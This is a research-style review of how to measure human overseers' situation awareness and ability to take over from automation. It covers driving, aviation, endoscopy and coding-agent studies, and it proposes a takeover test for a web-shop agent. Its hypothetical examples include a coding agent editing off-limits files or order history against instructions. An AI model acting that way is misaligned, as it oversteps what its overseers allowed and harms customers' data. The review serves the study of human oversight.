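The expert system then failed, and people had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked with automation had lower situation awareness than those who had worked by hand. They understood the situation less well (level 2), but their perception of it (level 1) was not reduced. People who had worked under full automation took the longest to decide, and intermediate levels of automation did less harm.

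People had perceived the data, so a failure to look is a poor explanation for their slow decisions. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause is that people process information passively when they only watch somebody else's decisions. Testers who asked only what was on the screen could have missed the problem entirely. The experiment is weaker evidence about the quality of takeovers, because someone who takes longer to decide may still decide well.

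Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, used a design that testers can still copy. Thirty students eliminated coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, with one of ten levels of automation. In two of their four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times at random moments, and each time the student had to work by hand for one minute. The other two trials had three freeze probes each and no failures. Separating the probes from the failures prevents the probe questions from drawing people's attention to information they will need in the takeover.

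In Endsley and Kaber's (1999) study, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, students dealt with the most boxes while the automation worked if they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out. But people recovered worse from a failure when they had not been carrying out the task themselves. According to Endsley's slides, they recovered most slowly when they could queue up tasks in advance. A developer who plans the work and hands an agent a list of tasks is in much the same position, so good results while the agent is running are poor evidence that the developer could continue without it.

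Awareness can be linked to recovery. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* reports that lower awareness accounted for slower detection of collisions after a failure. A takeover test, however, measures the recovery itself.

### Timing and judging takeovers in cars

Researchers on automated driving usually score takeovers by time and quality. In a typical test, a simulated car drives itself while the driver reads or plays a game. The car then signals the driver to take over, perhaps because a broken-down vehicle is blocking the lane. Takeover time runs from the signal to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or a pedal. Measures of quality include whether the car hits anything, how hard it brakes or swerves, how far it strays from its lane, whether the driver checks the mirrors, and the shortest time to collision (the distance to an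 obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it).

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, and the request to take over comes when a stationary vehicle is 210 metres ahead, or seven seconds away. One driver grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the next lane without looking. Another spends three seconds checking the road and mirrors, then brakes with 120 metres left. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 30²/(2 × 120) = 3.75 metres per second squared, which is firm but well within the tyres' grip. The first driver's takeover time is two seconds shorter, but the swerve could have caused a fatal crash if there had been a car in the next lane.

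Waiting too long is also dangerous. A driver who brakes after five seconds has 60 metres left and must decelerate at 7.5 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit on a dry road and beyond it on a wet one. Testers should therefore set a deadline based on the hazard and judge the quality of the takeover among people who meet it, instead of treating every faster response as an improvement.

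*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, gives another reason not to assume that drivers who take over quickly are ready to drive. Drivers responded faster when the situation was more urgent or they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when holding a device such as a phone. A short average time may therefore result from the researchers choosing an urgent scenario or including repeated trials.

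A takeover continues after the first touch of the controls. Schwarz, in a paper for a vehicle-safety conference, cites data on highly automated cars showing that drivers took about 15 seconds to regain control, and sometimes as long as 40 to fully stabilize the car. A tester who stops timing when the wheel first moves will miss most of this process.

Drivers are also poor judges of their own readiness. Scimex's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers "out of the loop" and at risk* describes research led by George Nasser in which people in automated mode rated their situation awareness higher than people who were driving did. Yet they travelled farther before reacting to both predictable hazards, such as a car with its indicator on, and unexpected ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

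### Taking the agent away from programmers

When a coding agent fails, the developer has to understand code they didn't write, find what is wrong with it and fix it. Researchers test this ability by asking people to explain the code, trace what it will do with a given input, find errors in it, or extend it without the agent.

Finished work cannot replace a test of whether the overseer can take over. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers three successive tasks to do with a coding agent, and half of them had a diagram of the project beside the chat. Everyone finished every task, so completion did not show who understood the project. The main comprehension scores were similar in both groups, but the developers with the diagram knew more about how parts of the project related to each other.

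*Beyond the Prompt* offers a reusable way to score explanations. Its ten developers added features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. After each task, they explained how they had worked, for up to three points, and how their solution worked, for up to four. Graders compared the second explanation with the code the developer had actually submitted:

| Points | Explanation of the solution |
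|---|---|
| 0 | Does not explain how it works |
| 1 | Gets a central mechanism wrong |
| 2 | Contains an important error, or covers only minor parts |
| 3 | Explains the central mechanism correctly but narrowly |
| 4 | Explains several mechanisms and much of the change |

The developer who passed 112 of 136 tests scored zero out of 14 across the first two tasks. "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files," they said. They asked the agent to check its own work in almost 30% of their prompts and rarely reviewed its output themselves. The developer who passed only 31 tests is a less clear case, because their score of 10 was just above the median of 9.5, and the four others with few passed tests and low understanding scores still averaged 8.5.

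Some people can describe a program that they couldn't repair, so Balepur and colleagues also tested whether the 54 students in their study could extend the game they had built. After the comprehension questions, students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, colour the symbols and add a reset button. For this task, every student had only the chatbot that gave short, generic snippets, because the researchers thought a complete ban on AI would be hard to enforce. Only 16% had expected to extend their code.

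The former agent users did about as well as the others. Their estimated advantage was four percentage points, with a 95% interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better. But they had started with more complete games, which may have made up for their weaker comprehension. A statistical model estimates a gain of about 18 points from the better starting code and a loss of about 20 from weaker comprehension. This split is less certain than the overall result because the researchers assigned the tools at random but not the students' comprehension. Still, a good extension score may reflect the agent's code more than the developer's ability. Testers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same code at takeover.

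Agent users scored lower than chatbot users on some of the comprehension questions. They correctly picked out their own code from two equivalent snippets 59% of the time, compared with 96% for chatbot users, and scored 63% against 86% on the purpose of a piece of code. The two groups scored nearly the same on predicting the effect of a change (74% and 75%). Agent users apparently still knew how their game behaved, which is useful for spotting that it has broken but less useful for finding the line that broke it.

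Reviewing the agent's edits may help, though the evidence is thin. The seven students who at some point accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on comprehension, compared with 62% for the six who at some point accepted edits just by sending the next prompt. The file-by-file group also knew more about web programming beforehand, but still scored below the average chatbot user.

### Finding errors in one's own code

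Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested debugging in a crossover experiment, in which each of 35 students, academics and professional developers worked under every condition. Participants wrote one short Java method by hand, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors, such as a plus changed to a minus, in the two finished methods and in a ready-made version of the third. Participants, who had not known they would be asked to debug, had to find the errors without running the code or looking anything up.

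| Code | Errors found | Wrongly marked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 3 of 127 marks | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 4 of 116 marks | 2 min 33 s |
| New to the participant | 66.9% | 17 of 134 marks | 4 min 8 s |

People finished searching for errors 20% faster in code they had written by hand than in code they had written with the chatbot. They also found 11% more errors in the handwritten code (88.5% versus 80%, a difference of 8.5 percentage points, or 12 errors out of 140). Using the chatbot had saved about ten minutes of programming, so the extra half-minute of searching hardly mattered here. The missed errors are more serious because the time saved doesn't make up for them.

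The third method makes the experiment especially useful for judging overseers because it shows how a complete newcomer would do. Chatbot users scored 13 points higher at finding errors in the code they had produced with the chatbot than in unfamiliar code, and scores for hand-written code were another 8.5 points higher. The chatbot users therefore kept about 60% of the advantage of writing the code by hand. This comparison is rough because the unfamiliar method contained five errors and the others four, but a score is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

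Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own hand-written code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot code. Somebody can notice that a plus has become a minus without understanding why it should be a plus. In a real failure, the agent's error is often present from the start, so there is no correct original to remember. To measure understanding, a tester should plant the error before the developer first sees the code, and ask the developer to fix it as well as mark the line it is on.

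The main statistic can also favor people who give up early. Oertel and colleagues divided each person's search time by the number of errors found, or used the whole search time if the person found none. Someone who finds nothing and gives up after a minute therefore scores 60 seconds per error, which is better than the 80 seconds of someone who finds three errors in four minutes. Participants found so many errors that this probably affected few scores, but it could affect more in a harder test. Reporting the share of people who succeed by a deadline avoids the problem.

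The tasks were small, and the chatbot was a modest model that the researchers ran themselves, so the gap may be a different size for somebody who supervises an agent across hundreds of files. Several participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the task. Participants did not compensate for the gap by testing generated code more thoroughly. Screen recordings showed about as much checking in both conditions, and ten people admitted checking the generated code only superficially.

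### Lost awareness and lost skill

These experiments tested people on code they had just produced. A developer who fails such a test may have lost track of the project but still be a good programmer, or may no longer be able to do the work on any project. To help tell these apart, the tester can give the developer a similar problem in a small program, explain correctly and thoroughly how the program works and what has gone wrong, and ask them to fix it without help. A developer who fails the takeover test but passes this one has mainly lost awareness of the project, and better displays or more frequent reviews might help. A developer who fails both needs practice or training.

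A developer who fails both tests may never have had the skill, so the failure does not prove that the agent caused a loss. In an Anthropic experiment by Shen and Tamkin, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, about half of them with AI assistance. Those with assistance averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Oertel and colleagues note that scores were lower especially among people who had delegated the writing of code. These developers were new to the library, so they had no skill with it to lose, but they learned less than they would have by doing the work.

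However, a study of 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues, cited by Oertel and colleagues, found no major differences in comprehension between people with and without AI. But developers in the study who let the AI direct the work did well only with its help and struggled when they had to transfer what they had learned.

Employers are unlikely to see either problem in their usual data. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and that controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. A company may know that its developers finish more work each month but not whether the newer ones could do any of it without AI.

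Showing an actual loss of skill requires testing people's unaided work before and after they start using AI. In the best-known example, from medicine, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the video during a bowel examination. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

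Before AI assistance was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterward, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this six-point difference is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other explanations are harder to rule out because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure or use similar centres without AI as a comparison. The patients also differed between the two periods, although the researchers adjusted for some of their characteristics. The doctors were busier in the later period, from which the study includes 1,382 examinations (734 of them with AI), compared with 795 from the earlier one. Tired or hurried doctors would miss more adenomas with or without AI.

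The examinations with AI give a further reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of the earlier examinations without AI. If doctors had only lost some unaided skill, one would expect the system to make up for it. The lower figure suggests that something about the patients or the working conditions also changed.

Even if AI did cause the drop, three months seems a short time for doctors who had done thousands of examinations to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have searched less actively because they had become used to waiting for a marker on the screen. A reminder or a few weeks without the system might reverse that habit. Testing the same doctors on recorded examinations, with instructions to search as carefully as they could, would help show whether they had lost the ability to spot adenomas or had only changed how they usually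 searched.

One test before and one after are not enough to detect a drop in an individual developer's score. Suppose a developer's score on a standard repair exercise varies by chance with a standard deviation of ten points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 10 × √2 ≈ 14 points, and only a drop of about 28 would be distinguishable from chance. With four tests before and four after, a drop of about 14 is enough. The exercises have to be equally difficult but different, since people remember solutions. Some colleagues who don't use the agent should take them too, in case everybody's scores change for another reason.

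People keep skills by using them, as Bainbridge argued, so a monthly unaided exercise also gives developers practice. This practice is welcome, but it may cause the tests to understate how much skill developers would lose without the monthly exercises.

### A takeover test for a coding agent

A complete takeover test can use the agent that is adding account deletion to a web shop. The shop must keep past orders when it deletes a customer's name and address, and no software test in the agent's plan checks this. The tester makes a disposable copy of the project with 200 invented customers, then prepares an edit that makes the deletion routine erase past orders too. The takeover test takes about two hours.

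1. **Supervision.** The developer supervises the agent in the usual way for about 40 minutes. They know that they are taking part in an evaluation but not what will happen. At a fixed point, the tester inserts the prepared edit as if the agent had written it.
2. **Noticing.** The agent tries out the deletion routine on the invented customers, ten a minute, and their orders start to disappear. The clock starts when the first order vanishes. The developer has 20 minutes to stop the agent.
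3. **Handover.** Once the developer has stopped the agent, or the 20 minutes are over, the tester withdraws it. A developer who noticed nothing learns only that one customer's orders are missing, so the tester can still measure the remaining steps.
4. **Diagnosis.** Before changing anything, the developer has up to 20 minutes to write down what is wrong, which part of the code causes it and what else it may have affected. The tester scores this from 0 to 4, with the scale for explanations above.
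5. **Recovery.** The developer has 40 minutes to restore the orders, repair the routine and finish the code for cancelling a deletion.

The tester then runs ten checks that the developer has not seen. They cover whether the missing orders are back, whether deletion now removes the right data and nothing else, whether cancelling works within seven days but not later, and whether the older features still work. One check is meant to catch developers who act too quickly. The project has a backup from the previous night, and restoring all of it brings back the missing orders but erases those that other invented customers placed in the morning.

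A colleague of similar experience who has never seen the session should get the same code and the same report of missing orders, and start at the diagnosis. The results might look like this, with figures invented for illustration:

| Measure | Developer A | Developer B | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop the agent | 1 min | 6 min | n/a |
| Customers whose orders vanished | 10 | 60 | n/a |
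| Diagnosis score | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Time to a correct diagnosis | Never | 5 min | 18 min |
| Checks passed, out of 10 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| New damage | Erased the morning's orders | None | None |

Developer A was the better monitor but failed the takeover. A saw orders disappearing, stopped the agent at once and restored the whole backup without finding out what had caused the loss. Developer B was slow to notice, which would matter a good deal with real customers, but understood the code well enough to repair it. B also reached the diagnosis 13 minutes sooner than the newcomer, who needed 18 minutes, so B had learned something from supervising the agent. If B had needed 18 minutes too, B would have known the code no better than the newcomer did.

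The tester should set the pass mark before anybody takes the test. A reasonable one here is that the developer restores every order within the time limit, identifies the cause and does no new damage. Developers who never finish count as failures. If they were left out of the average time, the group would look faster as more people gave up. If 12 of 20 developers pass, the pass rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 points, so a company would learn roughly how its developers do as a group. A single pass or failure is weak evidence about one person, and a second test would no longer surprise them.

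Before the test, the company must also decide which tools the developer may use after the handover. Withdrawing all AI shows whether the developer can work alone, which matters if the AI service goes down or the code is confidential. In many real failures, however, the developer could ask another agent to find the error. A test that allows this is closer to ordinary work, but the tester then needs to score the diagnosis more carefully, because the second agent may have written it. The tester can ask the developer to explain the cause of the error aloud with the screen off, and to predict what would happen to the morning's orders if somebody restored last night's backup.

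## Questionnaires, gaze, body signals and activity logs

A takeover test like this takes two hours of a developer's time and can surprise each person only once. A questionnaire takes five minutes, and a smartwatch, an eye tracker or a coding tool's activity log can record all day without interrupting anyone, so organisations tend to use these first. Questionnaires measure what people believe about themselves, eye trackers record where they look, body sensors roughly indicate how aroused or busy they are, and logs record what they clicked and typed. But an overseer can be confident, alert and busy without knowing that the agent has just edited a file that was off limits.

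### Rating one's own awareness

The most common self-rating is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which dates from 1990. After a task, people rate ten aspects of it from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, sort the ten into three groups:

- Demand (D): how unstable, complex and variable the situation was.
- Supply (S): how alert the person was, how much they concentrated, how they divided their attention, and how much mental capacity they had to spare.
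- Understanding (U): how much information they had, how good it was, and how familiar the situation was.

The tester adds up the ratings in each group and calculates

SART = U − (D − S).

Scores can range from −14 to 46. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 20 students after a military planning exercise. The students averaged 13.5 for understanding, 13.9 for demand and 20.15 for supply, so their average score was 13.5 − (13.9 − 20.15) = 19.75.

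Only three of the ten ratings concern understanding, and none of them refers to anything specific that the person should have understood. The formula can also give a higher score to someone who is less aware of what is happening. Suppose the web-shop agent has edited the order history against its instructions. A developer who hasn't noticed finds the session calm and simple, and rates it D = 6, S = 20 and U = 15, for a score of 29. Another developer has noticed and is trying to work out the damage. This developer finds the session unstable and complicated, and rates it D = 15, S = 22 and U = 15, for a score of 22.

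These figures are invented, but real scores also change with workload. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, pilots with few flying hours flew a simulator with and without a second task. The second task lowered their average SART score from 21.5 to 18.0. Their ratings of demand rose by 4.4 points and of supply by 1.6, which together account for 2.8 points of the 3.5-point drop. Their ratings of understanding did not change significantly.

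A heavier workload often reduces awareness. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that people inspecting a site with unmanned vehicles lost about 20% of their measured awareness as workload rose, but the relationship varied considerably between people. A score that mostly follows workload may therefore look accurate for a group but be wrong about individual overseers.

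Salmon and colleagues' exercise allows a direct comparison between SART and freeze probes. The students marked buildings, roads and hostile areas on a map as reports came in, and answered freeze probes at random moments. Their probe scores correlated at 0.66 with the accuracy of the finished map. Their SART scores did not correlate significantly with either map accuracy or probe scores. With 20 people, only a correlation above about 0.45 would have been significant, so the experiment could have missed a modest relationship. But earlier comparisons that Salmon and colleagues summarise gave similar results. SART and freeze-probe scores were unrelated among fighter pilots, and air traffic controllers who did better on questions about comprehension and projection tended to rate their understanding lower.

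Most of the studies behind the 2026 meta-review, *Measuring Situation Awareness*, likewise found no significant correlation between self-ratings and probes. *Measuring Situation Awareness* attributes this to self-ratings reflecting people's confidence and workload, which can both be worth knowing. A manager could reasonably ask developers whether they feel overloaded by permission prompts, but it would be a mistake to use their answers to judge whether they know what the agent is doing.

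### Rating the tendency to be complacent

Other questionnaires measure general traits. A 1993 scale measured "complacency potential", a person's tendency to monitor automation too little, mostly through questions about trust in technologies such as cash machines and automatic landing systems. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, wrote ten new statements that mention no particular technology and tested them by having 475 online workers rate how much they agreed with each.

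Based on people's answers, the statements fell into two groups of five. The first, Alleviating Workload, concerns handing work to automation, as in "Automation should be used to ease people's workload." The second, Monitoring, concerns watching the automation afterwards, as in "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." Confusingly, a high Monitoring score means that the person is less inclined to monitor. The two scores correlated at only 0.14, so people who like to delegate do not necessarily dislike checking. A tester should report the scores separately, since a total would mix two nearly unrelated attitudes.

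To validate the scale, the researchers asked the same people to imagine being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot of a full passenger jet. They rated how often they would monitor the system, from never to constantly. People with higher Monitoring scores tended to say they would monitor less (a correlation of −0.38). The Alleviating Workload score and the 1993 scale were barely correlated with these ratings (−0.07 and −0.08).

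If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of this size means that about 62% of people in the upper half on Monitoring would also be in the half who say they would monitor least, compared with 50% by chance. That would be a weak basis for choosing overseers even if people did exactly as they said. Some of the correlation also comes from asking nearly the same question twice. One Monitoring statement is about watching automation carefully for errors when busy, and the imagined situations ask how often one would monitor when busy.

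The study's participants did not monitor anything, so it did not show that high scorers check less or miss more failures. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend tests with eye tracking or real failures. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether one person is equally complacent about different technologies. The Berlin experiments give some reason to doubt that people are, because even within one simulator, the people who checked the aid's diagnoses were not the same people who checked its alarm.

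Another problem with using the score to judge a person is that someone who considers constant monitoring a waste of time is often right. The 120 file reads in the earlier example, for instance, were not worth checking. The scale may still be useful in research, such as for checking whether two groups of developers differed in attitude before an experiment began.

### Eyes, hearts and brains

Body signals are attractive partly because people can misjudge themselves but have less control over their pupils or pulse. Sensors also run continuously, without stopping the task as freeze probes do.

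Eye tracking has the most obvious connection with oversight, because someone who never looks at a display cannot read it. In an air traffic experiment that Merritt and colleagues cite, controllers who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. But looking is not enough to catch failures, because participants still missed them when two other teams moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where it was hard to avoid seeing.

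Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 25 studies that had recorded body signals along with a direct measure of awareness, such as SAGAT, SPAM or SART. Some eye-movement measures correlated with awareness, and the evidence for heart measures was mixed. Studies of EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, consistently found a correlation, but there were too few for a firm conclusion. EEG studies that found no correlation may also have gone unpublished, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

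Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, compared EEG with fNIRS, which shines near-infrared light through the skull to estimate how much oxygen the blood in the outer brain is carrying. They recorded EEG from 29 people and fNIRS from 24, with 18 people in both groups. Participants did simulated flying tasks at three levels of difficulty and, in a fourth condition, only monitored the automation. An engagement index calculated from the EEG predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers controlled for workload, difficulty, performance and differences between people. The fNIRS signal did not correlate with situation awareness.

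People's awareness scores were about half as high when they only monitored the tasks as when they did the tasks themselves, a large out-of-the-loop effect. EEG could also distinguish monitoring from active work with 76% accuracy, but this doesn't show how accurately it detects a loss of awareness. A company already knows whether its developers are writing code or watching an agent do it, and wants to know which of the people watching have lost track. If the four conditions supplied equal amounts of data, a program that always answered "active" would be right 75% of the time, so the 76% figure also means little unless the researchers balanced the two classes.

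### Predicting awareness from six sensors

*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to estimate situation awareness from body signals. Thirty-one people worked in a similar flight simulation for 24 minutes while six sensors recorded EEG, fNIRS, eye movements, heart activity, breathing and skin conductance. The simulation froze twelve times, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness. The study then tested how well a statistical model could predict their scores from the signals.

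The researchers tested the model by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, fitted the model to four of them, predicted the scores in the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They report accuracy as

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

A Q² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and a Q² of 0 is no better than predicting the average score every time.

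| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with all six sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| A separate model for each sensor, then combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye tracking only, then combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

When the researchers shuffled the scores, pairing the signals from one trial with the score from another, none of 50 shuffled versions of the six-sensor model did as well as the original. The signals therefore contain some information about awareness, but not much for judging an individual. With a Q² of 0.36, the typical prediction error is still √(1 − 0.36) = 80% of the error from giving everybody the average score. The result of 0.48 is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose those two sensors after seeing how well each had done on the same data.

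The first model failed completely on level 2, comprehension. For an overseer of a coding agent, comprehension includes knowing which requirements have no test and which edits went outside the task.

The cross-validation probably makes the results look better than they would be in use. Every participant appeared in all five parts, so the model always predicted scores for people whose other trials it had been trained on. Pupil measurements and brain waves differ a good deal between people, so a model can do fairly well by matching a pattern to a person who usually scores high. A company would have no earlier trials from a new developer. The relevant test is to fit the model to 30 people and predict the scores of the thirty-first. The researchers used a check of this kind to choose between models, but the published accuracy does not come from it.

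The second feature is that the researchers averaged each score over three consecutive freezes to reduce noise. Two neighbouring scores therefore share two thirds of their questions, and one may have been used to fit the model while the other was used to test it. Body signals drift slowly over a session, so neighbouring scores also come with similar signals, and this overlap could improve the model's test results. The comparison with shuffled data would not reveal the problem, because shuffling also separates neighbouring scores.

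Smith and colleagues themselves doubt that the predictions are accurate enough for operational use. Wet electrodes also take a long time to attach, and the signal gets worse whenever the wearer moves.

### Thirty-six programmers and 71 silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested most of these measures together on 36 people supervising a coding agent. It asked them to produce six short Python functions with the agent's help. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. Each function had to pass automatic checks before they handed it in, and they knew these checks covered only basic functionality.

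Each participant did six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, the code had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, the code had a silent defect but passed the checks. For example, one function was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Smart glasses recorded gaze, a watch recorded heart activity and breathing, and the software logged every keystroke and cursor movement.

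Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. One of the 72 planned tasks produced no usable result.

*Confidence.* After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they had missed the defect (79%). In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. They then saw their results, including any failures, but their confidence in tasks with silent defects barely changed in the second round. Self-rated Python skill was more informative. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

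*Thoroughness.* Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. These ratings worked better, but only when the researchers compared each person's ratings with one another. Participants who generally gave high ratings did not generally spend longer or run more tests than those who gave low ones. But when participants rated themselves higher than usual, they had tended to do more checking on that task. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they had fixed the defect, and only one rated that task lower. A team that collects such ratings should therefore look for scores that are low for that developer and ignore who has the highest average. Even these within-person comparisons may overstate the ratings' value, because participants gave the ratings afterwards,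 and finding a defect gave them good reason to think they had been thorough.

*Time and typing.* Tasks in which people fixed the silent defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. In the tasks where they fixed it, people also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%). Typing speed and cursor distance did not distinguish the two outcomes. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people may have been reading or thinking during the pauses. If so, a tool that counts activity would record the most useful minutes as idle.

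However, part of the time difference comes from finding the defect, because someone who finds it still has to repair it and test the code again, while someone who misses it just hands in the code. A fairer comparison would measure only the time until the person first recognises the defect. Time is also a poor guide across different tasks. Participants averaged 6.1 minutes on the function with the refunds, and nine of 12 fixed it. They averaged 8.7 minutes on one that merged overlapping classes in a timetable, but only one of 12 noticed that it also merged back-to-back classes. A minimum review time of seven minutes would therefore have favoured the task on which most participants missed the defect.

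*Gaze.* People made 147 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per minute in tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 167 in the others. But the 16 people who had one success and one miss made about seven more fixations per minute in the successful task. The overall gap evidently reflected differences between people, so anyone who used it to monitor an individual would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Fixation rates also do not show whether somebody looked at the faulty line. Recording how long people looked at that line might work better, since in the first Berlin experiment those who caught the aid's error spent longer on the readings that contradicted it.

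*Body signals.* The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. The watch's heart and breathing measures did not differ reliably between correct and faulty code, or between caught and missed defects. Arousal fell gradually over the session, probably because people were settling in. The researchers averaged the signals over whole tasks, so they could have missed a brief reaction when someone became suspicious.

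### From checking to fixing

The activity log became much more useful once the researchers considered what each action could have revealed. They read the logged actions together with the participants' messages to the agent and the inputs the participants had tried, and traced how far each of the 71 tasks got.

| Stage reached | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
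| Did any checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

The refund function shows how the stages differ. Rerunning the example from the instructions, or asking the agent to check its code, counts as checking but would probably not expose the error. A test with a cancelled charge is relevant to the requirements, but the agent handled cancellations correctly. To expose the error, the participant needed a test such as a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund, which should total zero but returns $50 in the faulty code. The participant then had to notice that the result was wrong and fix the calculation.

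The largest drop came between the second and third rows of the table. In 23 tasks, people did only generic checks. A dashboard that counted whether a developer had done anything besides the compulsory checks would have passed 92% of the tasks, although people fixed the defect in only 39%. In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of AI tools similarly said that long conversations can be mindless if the user mostly replies "yes" or "no" or asks the tool to fix whatever did not work.

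People also went wrong later in the sequence. In five tasks, the revealing result was on the screen but the participant did not realise what it meant. Similarly, people in the second Berlin experiment opened the right reading but could not report what it had shown. Researchers cannot use a log to tell these people from those who understood, unless it also records what people did next.

Comparing the two rounds strengthens the case against counting activity. Participants did some additional checking about as often in both rounds (33 of 36 tasks in the first and 32 of 35 in the second), but the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised the defect much more often, and their checks seem to have become more relevant, though the increase in relevance could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may have come from suspicion, because participants had just seen their failures.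 One said afterwards that the results had made them think there might be a trap in the questions.

Classifying checks in this way takes judgement. When a second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material, the two researchers agreed on 75% of it. Classifying also requires knowing what the defect is, which nobody does in ordinary work. A tester can avoid this problem by listing the necessary checks in advance, as the Berlin group did for its simulator. For the web shop, the list would include deleting a customer who has past orders and checking whether the orders are still there.

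The 39% catch rate depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose, so it can't be treated as a general rate. The stakes were also low, and one participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered.

### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues used the order of the tasks to examine whether an obvious failure makes people more vigilant. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came immediately after a task with an obvious defect, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. This would fit the idea that a single success is enough to make people relax again.

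The result is suggestive at best. The second group had only six people, and one more success would have doubled their rate. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the obvious one in the same round, and if vigilance had simply faded, the second group's rate would probably have been closer to that than 9%. The 39% is only a rough baseline, because half of those tasks were in the second round, when people had already seen an obvious failure in the first. The six people may just have been less skilled or less lucky. Testing this would require an experiment that randomly varies how many correct tasks follow a failure, with far more than six people in each group.

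## How well the measures predict a failed intervention

A low score on any of these measures is a reason to worry about an overseer only if low scorers are more likely to fail when the system does. Most studies compare groups who worked with different amounts of automation. Fewer have checked whether a person's score predicts that person's performance, and their results are weaker.

### The lumberjack effect

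The lumberjack effect is the claim that more automation helps people while it works and hurts them more when it fails. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested this claim in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over a later stage or does more of the work within a stage. For example, a tool that explains why a software test fails stops at interpretation, while an agent that also picks a fix and applies it covers all four stages.

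Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Tau is 1 if a measure rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if it shows no consistent direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
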